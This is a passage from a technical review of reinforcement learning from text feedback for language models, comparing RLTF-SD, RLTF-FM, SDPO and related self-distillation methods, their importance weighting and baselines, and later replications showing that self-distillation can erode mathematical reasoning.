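RLTF-SD starts from a general objective for a revision $y_1$ that the model sampled from the revision prompt $x_1$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\,A(y_1)\right].$$

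The trainer treats the fraction's denominator as a constant. If the denominator is the probability $q$ under the revision prompt, the fraction is the importance weight $p/q$ and the gradient is correct on average. If it is a frozen copy of the numerator, the fraction equals 1 and its gradient is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)$, with no importance weight. The variants differ in the factor that multiplies this gradient.

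| Variant | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Full weight | $\frac{p}{q}\,A$ |
| CISPO clipping | $A$ times $\frac{p}{q}$, forced into the range $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ |
| PPO clipping | $\frac{p}{q}\,A$, but zero if $A>0$ and the ratio is above the range, or $A<0$ and it is below |
| No weight (RLTF-SD) | $A$ |
| Imitation of correct revisions | $R$, which is 1 or 0 |

The company MiniMax introduced CISPO, which limits the weight but is meant to keep every token's gradient. The experiments apply the weights token by token. Song and colleagues discuss the full weight at length, but the only weighted runs in their published comparison use the two clipped versions.

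### A baseline that erases the signal

The advantage $A$ also needs a baseline. GRPO would use the mean reward of the revisions, and with good critiques that choice works badly. If each of $N$ revisions succeeds with probability $p_1$, all of them get the same reward with probability

$$p_1^N + (1-p_1)^N.$$

When all $N$ revisions in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero. With $N = 8$, this happens in 66% of groups for $p_1 = 0.95$ and in 92% for $p_1 = 0.99$, so the first turn gets less training signal as the critic improves. Leaving each revision out of its own baseline doesn't help, because the others all have the same reward.

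RLTF-SD uses the mean reward of the first answers instead:

$$A_i = R(y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_0^j).$$

Suppose two of eight first answers are right and every revision is right. The revision baseline gives every revision an advantage of 0, while the first-turn baseline gives each one +0.75. With the first-turn baseline, the signal appropriately fades only when the first answers become reliable.

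Song and colleagues prove that this baseline adds no bias, because the first-turn rewards are already fixed when the model samples a revision. But the proof relies on the importance weight, which their final algorithm drops. Without the weight, the baseline affects both what the update optimises and how noisy it is. In the earlier counting example, the first-turn baseline starts at 0.1 and the revision baseline at 0.8, and the unweighted update is about four times as large with the first-turn baseline.

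The first-turn baseline also shifts the method from imitating correct revisions to mostly discouraging failed ones as first answers improve during training. When all the first answers fail, the baseline is zero, so correct revisions get +1, failed ones get 0, and the distillation term only imitates correct revisions. When seven of eight first answers succeed, a correct revision gets only +0.125 and a failed one gets −0.875. Negative updates are riskier than positive ones for text that the policy rarely writes.

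Another candidate was the improvement from each first answer to its revision, $R(y_1) - R(y_0)$. Song and colleagues rejected it mainly because a single first-turn reward is noisier than a mean of eight, but also because it ignores cases where both attempts succeed. The second objection matters little in their experiments, most of which end an episode as soon as an answer is right. In those experiments, every revision follows a wrong answer, so the improvement equals the revision's reward.

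### Results on puzzles, maths and stories

The trained model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was the much larger Qwen3-235B. The critic received the question and the answer but no reference solution. It had to give concrete hints in under 200 words and end with a verdict. For the revision, the trained model was prompted to write a fresh solution that did not mention the critique.

RLTF-SD combines distillation with the ordinary two-turn GRPO terms for both answers, which have a coefficient of 0.1, and uses no KL penalty. The table gives first-answer scores at the last checkpoint. The maths scores are averages over 32 samples per question, and the brackets show the training set. Language models graded the stories and other writing on a scale from 1 to 10.

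| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
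| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles but small on maths. On MATH500, the gain over GRPO is 2.2 points after training on DAPO and 4.0 points after training on DeepMath. The differences on AIME24 mean little because the test is so small.

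Shortest Path, where the model must find a route through a small grid, may make the method look better than it is. Song and colleagues observed that under single-turn GRPO the model got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid, so its score of 0.385 may be little more than the share of grids that have no route. A critique that points to an open square immediately stops the model from defaulting to that answer.

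Feedback Descent uses feedback to rewrite the prompt and never changes the model's weights. On LitBench it scored 8.25, close to RLTF-SD and well above GRPO's 6.83. Apparently a few written instructions can capture much of what the LitBench grader rewards. The advantage did not carry over to WritingBench, where Feedback Descent scored 5.30, below the untrained model. RLTF-SD kept part of its lead there, although its training covered only stories.

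### Why two-turn training rarely reaches the first answer

Two-turn GRPO did teach the model to use critiques. The next table compares first answers with the answers after a critique.

| Test | Two-turn GRPO: first | Two-turn GRPO: second | RLTF-SD: first | RLTF-SD: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.352 | 0.636 | 0.802 | 0.896 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.950 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.989 |
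| Shortest Path | 0.384 | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.892 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.523 | 0.692 | 0.548 | 0.725 |
| LitBench | 6.41 | 8.02 | 8.80 | 9.20 |

On Shortest Path, the model trained with two-turn GRPO solved 84% of the grids with a critique and 38% without one. RLTF-SD almost closed that gap, and its first answers without a critique were about as good as the GRPO model's answers with one. On MATH500, RLTF-SD did not narrow the gap, which was 17 points with two-turn GRPO and 18 with RLTF-SD.

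The printed examples suggest one possible reason, which is that critiques of puzzles carry over to new problems better than critiques of maths. A critique on Shortest Path recommends checking all four directions from every visited cell, which is useful on any grid. One on a DeepMath problem notes that 54,872 plus 1,969 is 56,841, which helps only with that sum. Song and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the test puzzles resemble the training puzzles more closely than the test maths resembles the training maths, but both explanations could be true.

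Binary Matrix, which asks for each cell's distance to the nearest zero, is the exception to the weak transfer. On this task, two-turn GRPO alone came close to RLTF-SD. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from these results that the extra benefit of distilling revisions depends on the task and the training setup. It isn't clear why Binary Matrix is different. The untrained model solved only 0.1% of the matrices, with or without a critique, so the critiques did not supply correct answers from the start. When success is that rare, the results may depend heavily on when a run happens to get its first few rewards, and the table has no error bars.

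The low starting scores also suggest a role for the two-turn terms in RLTF-SD, since the model probably had to learn to revise before its revisions were worth copying. The untrained model gained nothing from a critique on two of the three puzzles, and on the third, Knights and Knaves, its accuracy rose only from 5.8% to 11.9%. In an example from step 89 of the Knights and Knaves run, the revision corrects both characters that the first attempt got wrong, though it never shows the deductions behind its answer. On maths, where critiques raised the untrained model's score from 0.376 to 0.583, the two-turn terms started at zero and grew during training.

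### How much comes from the critique

To separate the effect of the critique from that of the second attempt, Song and colleagues replaced the critique with one sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did much worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The change made little difference to two-turn GRPO's first answers on Knights and Knaves, as one would expect if the critiques had hardly affected those answers anyway.

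So the critique's content matters, but it comes from Qwen3-235B, a model roughly 30 times the size of the learner. On one grid, the critic listed every square on the route from start to finish, and the revision turned that list into moves. Training on that revision is close to copying the critic's solution. The experiments don't include a weaker critic or Llama critiquing itself, either of which would show how much of the gain is distillation from a stronger model.

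### What the weighting comparison found

Song and colleagues report the comparison as training curves for Knights and Knaves and for MATH500 after training on DAPO. Unweighted RLTF-SD with the first-turn baseline did best. The same update with the revision baseline did worse, and imitating only the correct revisions did worse still. Both clipped versions of the importance weight made training unstable.

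Imitation can still help. Amin and Yildirim (2026), in *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation*, combined it with GRPO on grade-school maths, using the model as its own critic. This beat plain GRPO for two small models when both methods sampled six answers per question, but they did not try a baseline on the imitated revisions.

Song and colleagues summarise the weighting result as variance dominating bias, and support it with a measurement on AIME24. They compared the probabilities of the same text under the two prompts:

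| Log-ratio between the prompts | Value |
|---|---|
| Average per answer | 142.16 |
| Average per token | 0.129 |
| Standard deviation per token | 0.551 |

For text sampled from the revision prompt, $\log(p/q)$ must be negative on average, so the 142 is presumably $\log(q/p)$. A typical revision would then have an importance weight of $e^{-142}$, or about $10^{-62}$. If the log-weights are roughly normal, an average weight of 1 requires them to have a variance of about 284, which makes the second moment of the weights about $e^{284}$, or $10^{123}$. No batch is large enough to average out weights that vary this much, so importance weighting won't work on whole answers of this length.

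But the weighted runs used token-level weights, for which the same measurement is much less worrying. If the log-ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.551, the effective sample size is $e^{-0.551^2}$, or 74% of the batch. The true distribution probably has heavier tails, as Song and colleagues suspect, but clipping bounds the weights. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, all CISPO weights lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and the effective sample size cannot fall below 96% of the batch. Variance from the weights can hardly have made such a run unstable.

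*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that clipping interpolates between the two extremes, with a clip width of zero giving exactly the unweighted update. A narrow clip should therefore behave much like RLTF-SD, which deepens the puzzle. One possible explanation is that the CISPO formula Song and colleagues print, differentiated as written, gives no gradient to tokens whose ratio is outside the clipping range. Those are the tokens that the critique changed most, so the model would not be trained on what was new in the revision.

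PPO clipping causes a related problem. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* notes that when two policies differ from the start, PPO clips some tokens before any learning has happened. Tokens that the critique encouraged lose their gradient in a failed revision, while in a successful one the importance ratio shrinks their gradient. This lost signal could explain poor results even if the noise were harmless.

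### Evidence from hints and from subjective rewards

Earlier experiments with hints had produced nearly the opposite result. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) gave the model a hint whenever all its attempts at a maths problem failed. GPT-4o wrote the hints from human solutions. The model then trained on its hinted answers with the hint removed from the prompt, which creates the same mismatch as removing a critique.

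Training was stable when the denominator of the importance weight included the hint and PPO clipping was turned off. With clipping on, training diverged after about 50 steps. Training was also unstable when the denominator left out the hint, which for fresh samples means no correction at all. The stable version averaged 51.0% on seven maths benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, against 49.3% for GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model and longer answers, it averaged 56.3%, against 52.9% for GRPO.

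The two papers agree that PPO clipping works badly on guided text but disagree about dropping the importance weight, possibly because their baselines differ. Nath and colleagues use the mean over plain and hinted answers together, so on a problem where every plain answer failed, a failed hinted answer gets a negative advantage as soon as another hinted answer succeeds. Without a weight, this lowers the probability of text the policy might never have written. In RLTF-SD, the baseline on such a problem is zero, so failed revisions have no effect. Nath and colleagues' stable runs with hints also reshaped the weights further, so they do not show that the plain importance weight is enough. In their theorem, the benefit of correctly weighted hints is proportional to the model's chance of success without them, which is tiny on the problems that need hints.

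The baseline cannot be the full explanation, because DITTO, a later method, also pools first answers and revisions in one group and omits the correction for the prompt. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate people in ten kinds of task, from negotiation to predicting a fictional character's decisions. The model's average score was 0.726, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 before training, and it beat GRPO on eight tasks. The runs lasted about 100 steps, so a slow drift might not have appeared yet.

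DITTO also tests the unweighted approach with less reliable rewards, since a small model, GPT-5-nano, was the judge in training on most tasks. Some of the largest gains were on multiple-choice tests with fixed answers, such as a rise from 0.69 to 0.80 on characters' decisions, so the model learned more than how to score well with a judge. Each test used only about 100 examples, though, so a gain of that size is at most about two standard errors.

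Dropping the importance weight is a sensible default for an 8-billion-parameter model on short reasoning tasks with dependable rewards, where it beat two clipped token-level alternatives. The remaining bias may be less mild than Song and colleagues say. According to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), the bias from removing the weight grows with the mismatch between the two policies, and a log-ratio of 142 per answer is an enormous mismatch.

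Accuracy is also a poor measure of this bias. In the counting example, the unweighted update shifts the model from its own correct method to the critic's, but the score stays the same. If a flawed judge preferred the critic's phrasing, the score would go up. An importance weight would have reduced the influence of that phrasing. Song and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may be noisy or subjective, but they compared weighting only on tasks with checkable answers. They also used only one model and trained it with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights. The bias might matter more in larger models or in runs much longer than the Shortest Path run, which lasted about 600 steps.

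### Predicting the critique instead

RLTF-FM avoids the weighting problem by not training the first-turn policy on revisions. It shows the model the question and its own answer, and trains it to write the critique $c$ that the critic gave:

$$\ell = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y).$$

The answer $y$ is only context, so this is ordinary supervised learning on the critic's words. The trainer adds this loss to two-turn GRPO with a coefficient of 0.2. RLTF-FM outperformed RLTF-SD on all three puzzles and both MATH500 tests but did worse on both writing tests.

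Song and colleagues argue that learning to criticise answers helps a model improve them because rewards are rare. If a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of answers succeed, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single answer's gradient is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}$ in any direction, so finding even the sign of one component takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0$ answers. For Binary Matrix at the start of training, that is about 1,000 answers. A critique, by contrast, gives the model something to learn from every failed answer.

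The second part of the argument is that successful answers may carry information about only a few of the directions in which the model's internal representation of questions and answers could change, and that predicting critiques can move it in the others. The proof assumes that the critiques cover those other directions and that the answers still come from the untrained model. Song and colleagues say that the proof does not establish any gain in reward.

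Song and colleagues let their trained models critique and revise their own answers for up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. On maths, using reinforcement learning to reward helpful self-critiques barely improved on two-turn GRPO. Adding the prediction loss improved results substantially, mostly in the first few rounds.

A model can improve at a task by training on its own explanations of its attempts, even without an outside critic. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt software repairs, look at the test results and explain what had gone right or wrong. They then trained it only on the explanations, without reinforcing any of its actions. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, while GRPO reached 48.0%. The difference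 between the two methods is six tasks and could easily be chance.

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combines the two kinds of training, using feedback prediction alongside a self-teacher that scores the agent's actions after receiving the feedback. Its derivation treats prediction as a complement to policy learning, because the prediction loss trains the model to anticipate an action's results and leaves the choice of action to the self-teacher term.

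## SDPO: using feedback to score the original answer

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues proposed in January 2026, removes the need to choose an importance weight. RLTF-SD trains on a sampled revision, whereas SDPO keeps the model's first answer and rescores it using a self-teacher, which is the same model with the feedback in its prompt.

The feedback $f$ comes from a program or a judge and may be as simple as an error message. The self-teacher generates no new text, so it can process all positions of the answer at once, which is much faster than sampling a revision. Training moves the model's ordinary next-token probabilities towards the self-teacher's.

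### The loss, with a worked example

The loss adds up the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions over the tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

The bar means that the trainer treats the self-teacher's probabilities as constants. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues show that a gradient step on this loss is a policy-gradient step in which a token's advantage is the log of the ratio of its probability with the feedback to its probability without it. Every candidate token at each position gets an advantage, including tokens that the model did not write. To save memory, the trainer computes advantages only for the 20 or 100 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

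In the paper's example, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n because a Python range stops one short of its end point. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model's probabilities change at only a few tokens, around where the end point should now be `n` instead of `n + 1`.

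Suppose that after `range(1, n` the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.95 and the closing bracket 0.05, and that seeing the feedback reverses these probabilities. The plus sign then gets an advantage of $\log(0.05/0.95)$, or about −2.9, and the bracket gets +2.9. The self-teacher scores each token given the prefix the model actually wrote, so the 1 after the plus sign may still be a sensible continuation and have an advantage near zero. Most of the penalty therefore goes to the token that introduced the error. GRPO would have given every token of the failed answer the same negative advantage, including the correct ones.

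Most people would say that the numbers from 1 to n include n, so the first answer in the example was right and the feedback added a new requirement. SDPO's loss contains no reward that could correct for this, so training on enough feedback of this kind would teach the model to leave out n for users who never asked for that.

### Where the update leads

SDPO samples the answer on-policy, but its target still comes from a prompt that contains the feedback. In the earlier counting example, if we treat each answer as a single token, the gradient on an answer's logit is its first-turn probability multiplied by the difference between its advantage and the average advantage.

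| | A (wrong) | B (right, ordinary method) | C (right, critic's hint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without feedback | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Probability with feedback | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| SDPO advantage | −1.50 | 1.20 | 3.91 |
| Exact gradient of expected reward | −0.090 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| SDPO gradient | −0.268 | 0.217 | 0.051 |
| Unweighted training on revisions | −0.650 | 0.207 | 0.443 |

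B initially gains about four times as much as C under SDPO, nine times as much under the exact gradient, and less than half as much under unweighted training on revisions. SDPO's first steps are therefore fairly close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The end point is different, because the loss reaches zero only when the two distributions match. With a fixed self-teacher, training therefore ends with probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C. C becomes the most common answer, but the wrong answer A remains because the self-teacher still sometimes gives it. Imitating only the correct revisions would at least have eliminated A.

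In practice the self-teacher can improve along with the model, since they share weights, but this makes training unstable. If the self-teacher always uses the newest weights, any drift in the model also shifts its target. Hübotter and colleagues tried two remedies. The first gives the self-teacher its own weights $\theta'$, which follow the model's weights slowly as an exponential moving average:

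$$\theta' \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta' + \alpha\,\theta.$$

The second, a trust region, mixes the log-probabilities of the initial and current self-teachers, giving the current one weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the moving average reached a best accuracy of 49.3% on a coding benchmark within 90 steps, and the trust region reached 50.6%. A self-teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%, and an unrestrained one reached 36.1% before training diverged. For tasks without written feedback, they also replaced the KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that tends to be more stable.

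### Results on code, science and tool use

The coding benchmark was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct program from the same group of attempts if there was one. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many sampled answers.

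Hübotter and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on correct programs that the initial self-teacher had written after seeing the feedback. This off-policy version reached 42.7% and needed twice as many samples per step. On this benchmark, scoring the model's own answers clearly worked better than training it to imitate feedback-guided ones.

Both kinds of feedback contributed. After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% with test output alone, 42.6% with the model's own correct programs alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%. With the attempt in its prompt, the self-teacher tended to repeat it, and the trained model's output became less varied.

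The science and tool-use tasks provided no written feedback, so SDPO used a correct answer from the same group as feedback. Averaged over two models, four sciences and one tool-use task, SDPO reached 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Chemistry accounts for about nine tenths of this lead. Without chemistry, the published scores average 67.4% for SDPO and 67.1% for GRPO.

SDPO can also learn from problems on which no revision succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues picked 19 hard coding problems and trained a separate copy of the model on each. For 15 of them, the initial self-teacher never produced a working program in a single try, so a method that imitates correct revisions would have had nothing to train on. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling. The paper's headline claim that SDPO needs a third as many attempts applies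 to one point on the curve of success rate against attempts, and on average it needed about a fifth fewer.

SDPO depends on how well the model uses feedback in its prompt. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

SDPO's answers on the science and tool-use tasks were also about a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait I'm going in circles", and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model used 764 tokens and chose the right one. Hübotter and colleagues describe this as more efficient reasoning.

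### What a model stops writing when it has the solution

Kim, Luo and colleagues (March 2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that shorter answers can be a bad sign. They first tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 100 maths problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time. They varied what the prompt contained and counted the model's uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

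| In the prompt, besides the problem | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote with a full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution, including the reasoning behind it | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model expressed less doubt as the prompt revealed more information. Shorter responses explain only part of this drop, since doubt words also fell from about 1.4 to 0.5 per 100 tokens.

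To test whether this matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, and separately on 800 correct answers it had written with access to the full solution.

| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| 800 unguided correct answers | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| 800 solution-guided correct answers | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

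Training on the unguided answers left the model's AIME24 score about the same, while training on the guided ones cut it by more than half. The model had written all the answers itself, and all were correct, so filtering for correct revisions, as several earlier methods do, would not have prevented the drop.

The experiment shows that a correct answer can be a bad training example when the model wrote it with information it will not have later. It does not prove that the missing doubt words caused the damage, because the guided answers were also about six times shorter and so contained less calculation and fewer abandoned approaches.

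### SDPO on mathematics

This fine-tuning was off-policy with respect to the question alone, which may explain some of its harm. But Kim and colleagues found that much of the harm remained with SDPO, which removes that mismatch. They trained the same model on about 14,000 maths problems. GRPO raised its AIME24 score from 54.7 to 56.0. SDPO with full solutions in the self-teacher's prompt cut the AIME24 score by about 40% and the score on the easier AMC23 by about 15%. Showing the self-teacher only the final write-up of each solution made these drops smaller but did not eliminate them.

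On-policy sampling ensures that the training text is something the model would write from the question alone, but it doesn't remove the self-teacher's information advantage. The self-teacher scores each token with the solution in view, and a token that is unnecessary once the solution is known may be very useful to a model that still has to find it.

The log-ratio of the two probabilities in the advantage formula is the pointwise mutual information between a token and the feedback, which measures how much more predictable the token becomes once the feedback is known. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation in mathematics, uses this to explain why the model expresses less doubt. Seeing a solution makes the solution's steps easy to predict, so they get positive advantages. Words like "wait" and "maybe" become less likely because there is nothing left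 to search for, so they get negative advantages.

In the counting example, a model that has just arrived at 53 might write "Wait, did I count some numbers twice?" and so find the right answer without the critique. A model that can see the critique doesn't need to ask this question, so SDPO would make the question less likely.

Kim and colleagues found that the gap between the model's and the self-teacher's predictions was larger than average at every doubt word they examined, and up to 6.8 times the average at "Hmm". Besides changing the model's vocabulary, SDPO made its next-token predictions more confident.

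One AIME problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that certain sums have given values. The GRPO model derived that each column must add up to 9 and the top row to 8, rechecked its reasoning several times, and got the correct answer, 45. The SDPO model derived the same two facts but did not apply the second, so it counted ten possibilities for each column and answered 1,000. It checked its result against the example in the problem, but that example satisfies both conditions, so the check could not reveal the error.

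Asking for more doubt did not solve the problem. Prompting the self-teacher to write a full solution with as much uncertainty as possible raised the number of doubt words in guided answers from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below 182.5. SDPO with this prompt did slightly better but still lowered the model's scores considerably. A learning rate ten times smaller only delayed the decline.

Updating the self-teacher along with the model made the decline worse, although it had helped a little in Hübotter and colleagues' coding experiments. Kim and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which a more confident model becomes a more confident self-teacher.

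### The test that penalises doubt words

All of this evidence is correlational, apart from the changes to the prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore suppressed doubt in ordinary GRPO, with no self-teacher and no solution. Wherever the model had written one of the ten words, they replaced the advantage $A_t$ with

$$\tilde{A}_t = \min(A_t, -0.5),$$

so that training discouraged the word even in a correct answer. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than under SDPO.

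This is good evidence that suppressing such words is enough to harm mathematical reasoning, but it does not show how much of SDPO's loss comes about in this way. Kim and colleagues plausibly suggest that the drop was smaller because a list of ten words misses many expressions of doubt, but SDPO may also do harm unrelated to doubt. Some of the words also do more than express uncertainty. "Check" and "alternatively" often begin a verification or a new approach, and a model that avoids the word may lose the step that would have followed. The experiment is probably best read as evidence about the loss of checking and searching, which the doubt words often signal.

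### Why chemistry improved and mathematics did not

Kim and colleagues attribute the opposite results to task coverage, meaning how varied the training problems are and how far the test goes beyond them. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main kinds, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test uses the same kinds. A model can learn a short routine for each and rarely needs to reconsider. The maths problems vary much more, and the benchmarks include types the model did not train on.

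They tested this by training Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On unseen benchmarks, GRPO improved as the number of problems grew. SDPO lowered scores most when trained on the fewest problems, and even with the full set it stayed below the untrained model. Training can therefore produce high scores on a narrow set of tasks while making the model worse at others. The test doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because a smaller set also means more repetitions of each problem, and nobody varied the diversity of problems while holding their number fixed.

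The models also differed in how much doubt they expressed before training. The chemistry experiments used Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, and in that mode it answers briefly and seldom expresses doubt. SDPO also did little harm to mathematics in that mode, lowering the AIME24 score from 25% to 23% and raising the AMC23 score from 67% to 73%. The large losses occurred in models that normally reason at length, so the difference between the chemistry and mathematics results is partly due to the models used.

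### Replies from later in 2026

Kim and colleagues had noticed that the LiveCodeBench experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, and held back only half of each problem's test cases during training. In October, *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. The table gives the change in accuracy on the unseen problems after 200 steps, in percentage points.

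| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO's programs passed held-out tests for the training problems, so it had learned to solve those problems and not just to pass particular tests, but the skill did not carry over to new problems. SDPO's original lead over GRPO also depended on when training stopped. Hübotter and colleagues compared the two at 80 steps, when SDPO was ahead on the training problems, but GRPO overtook it on the two Qwen models after about 160 steps.

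Adhinarta and colleagues came closer to reproducing the science results when they tested each model on the subject it was trained on. SDPO averaged 66.1% and GRPO 67.0%, and chemistry was again the only subject in which SDPO was clearly ahead. But training on a single science with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other four tasks by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about 1 point.

Hübotter and colleagues had found less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO after training on code. Robert and Qader called the question unresolved before this replication. The results may differ because the original science runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the coding runs, and Adhinarta and colleagues kept those settings.

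They also compared the direction of SDPO's update with the one that would raise the reward on unseen problems. If the self-teacher were the best policy under a KL penalty, the policy gradient and the distillation gradient would point the same way. Such a teacher would keep B nine times as common as C in the counting example, whereas the feedback there makes C more common than B. On LiveCodeBench, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was −0.17, 0.01 and 0.06 for SDPO on the three models, and 0.12, 0.07 and 0.42 for GRPO. The SDPO gradients barely varied between runs, while GRPO's were very noisy. SDPO therefore has low variance but is biased, like unweighted training on revisions, and in this case the bias seems to have outweighed the benefit of low variance.

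### Does the self-teacher know where the mistake is?

SDPO works best if the feedback lets the self-teacher find the wrong step. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this for On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a close relative of SDPO that puts a worked solution in the self-teacher's prompt. With the solution, three Qwen3 models solved 41% to 64% of hard problems that they otherwise almost never solved. But when asked to judge whether partial answers were correct so far, they flagged only 13% to 26% of the ones with an error. The solution lets a model finish the problem correctly without working out where the earlier attempt went wrong.

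That test relied on an explicit verdict. Qiu and Agarwal also checked the token probabilities, which could in principle be more sensitive, and found that they did not reliably favour correct answers over incorrect ones.

OPSD's gains may not come from the solution. In its original set-up, the self-teacher has its thinking mode on while the student has it off. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it with thinking off on three competition benchmarks. Its average score rose from 19.3% to 33.1% with the right solution in the self-teacher's prompt, to 33.2% with a solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% with no solution. Qiu and Agarwal also found that self-teachers without the solution often did as well or better. Most of the gain seems to come from copying the thinking mode's style into the non-thinking mode.

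### Repairs, and the case for critiques

Several later methods try to keep the useful part of the self-teacher's signal. Purified OPSD, as Robert and Qader describe it, shows a second teacher the answer without the problem and subtracts what its predictions share with the main teacher's. *MASS* (2026) hides different parts of the solution in turn and keeps only corrections that seem reliable. *DemoPSD* (2026) follows the self-teacher less closely where its predictions differ a lot from the student's, on the grounds that the solution has probably distorted them. This may suit long solutions better than short critiques, since in the "Don't include n" example the largest disagreement is the correction itself.

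*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the self-teacher a critique instead of a reference solution. A critic with access to the reference solution goes through the student's answer step by step, copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting only the wrong ones in the student's style. The critique changes the self-teacher's predictions mainly at the mistakes, whereas a reference solution changes them throughout the answer, including the correct steps. Robert and Qader report a gain of 5.3 points over a self-teacher with the reference solution and 16.1 points over GRPO. They tested only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on deliberately hard problems.

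*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) restricts the signal further. It keeps GRPO and adds a critique-based term only for wrong answers, and only on the sentence that the critique quotes and the 50 tokens after it. This raised accuracy on out-of-domain tests by 5.5 points over GRPO alone. A reference-based self-teacher gave almost the same gain, 5.8 points, and adding critiques to that method raised accuracy by another 3.9 points. When the student wrote the critiques itself, about two thirds of the 3.9-point gain remained. The student could read the verified solution while writing them, so this version still relies on information that is missing in ordinary use.

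## Corrected actions and critiques in agent training

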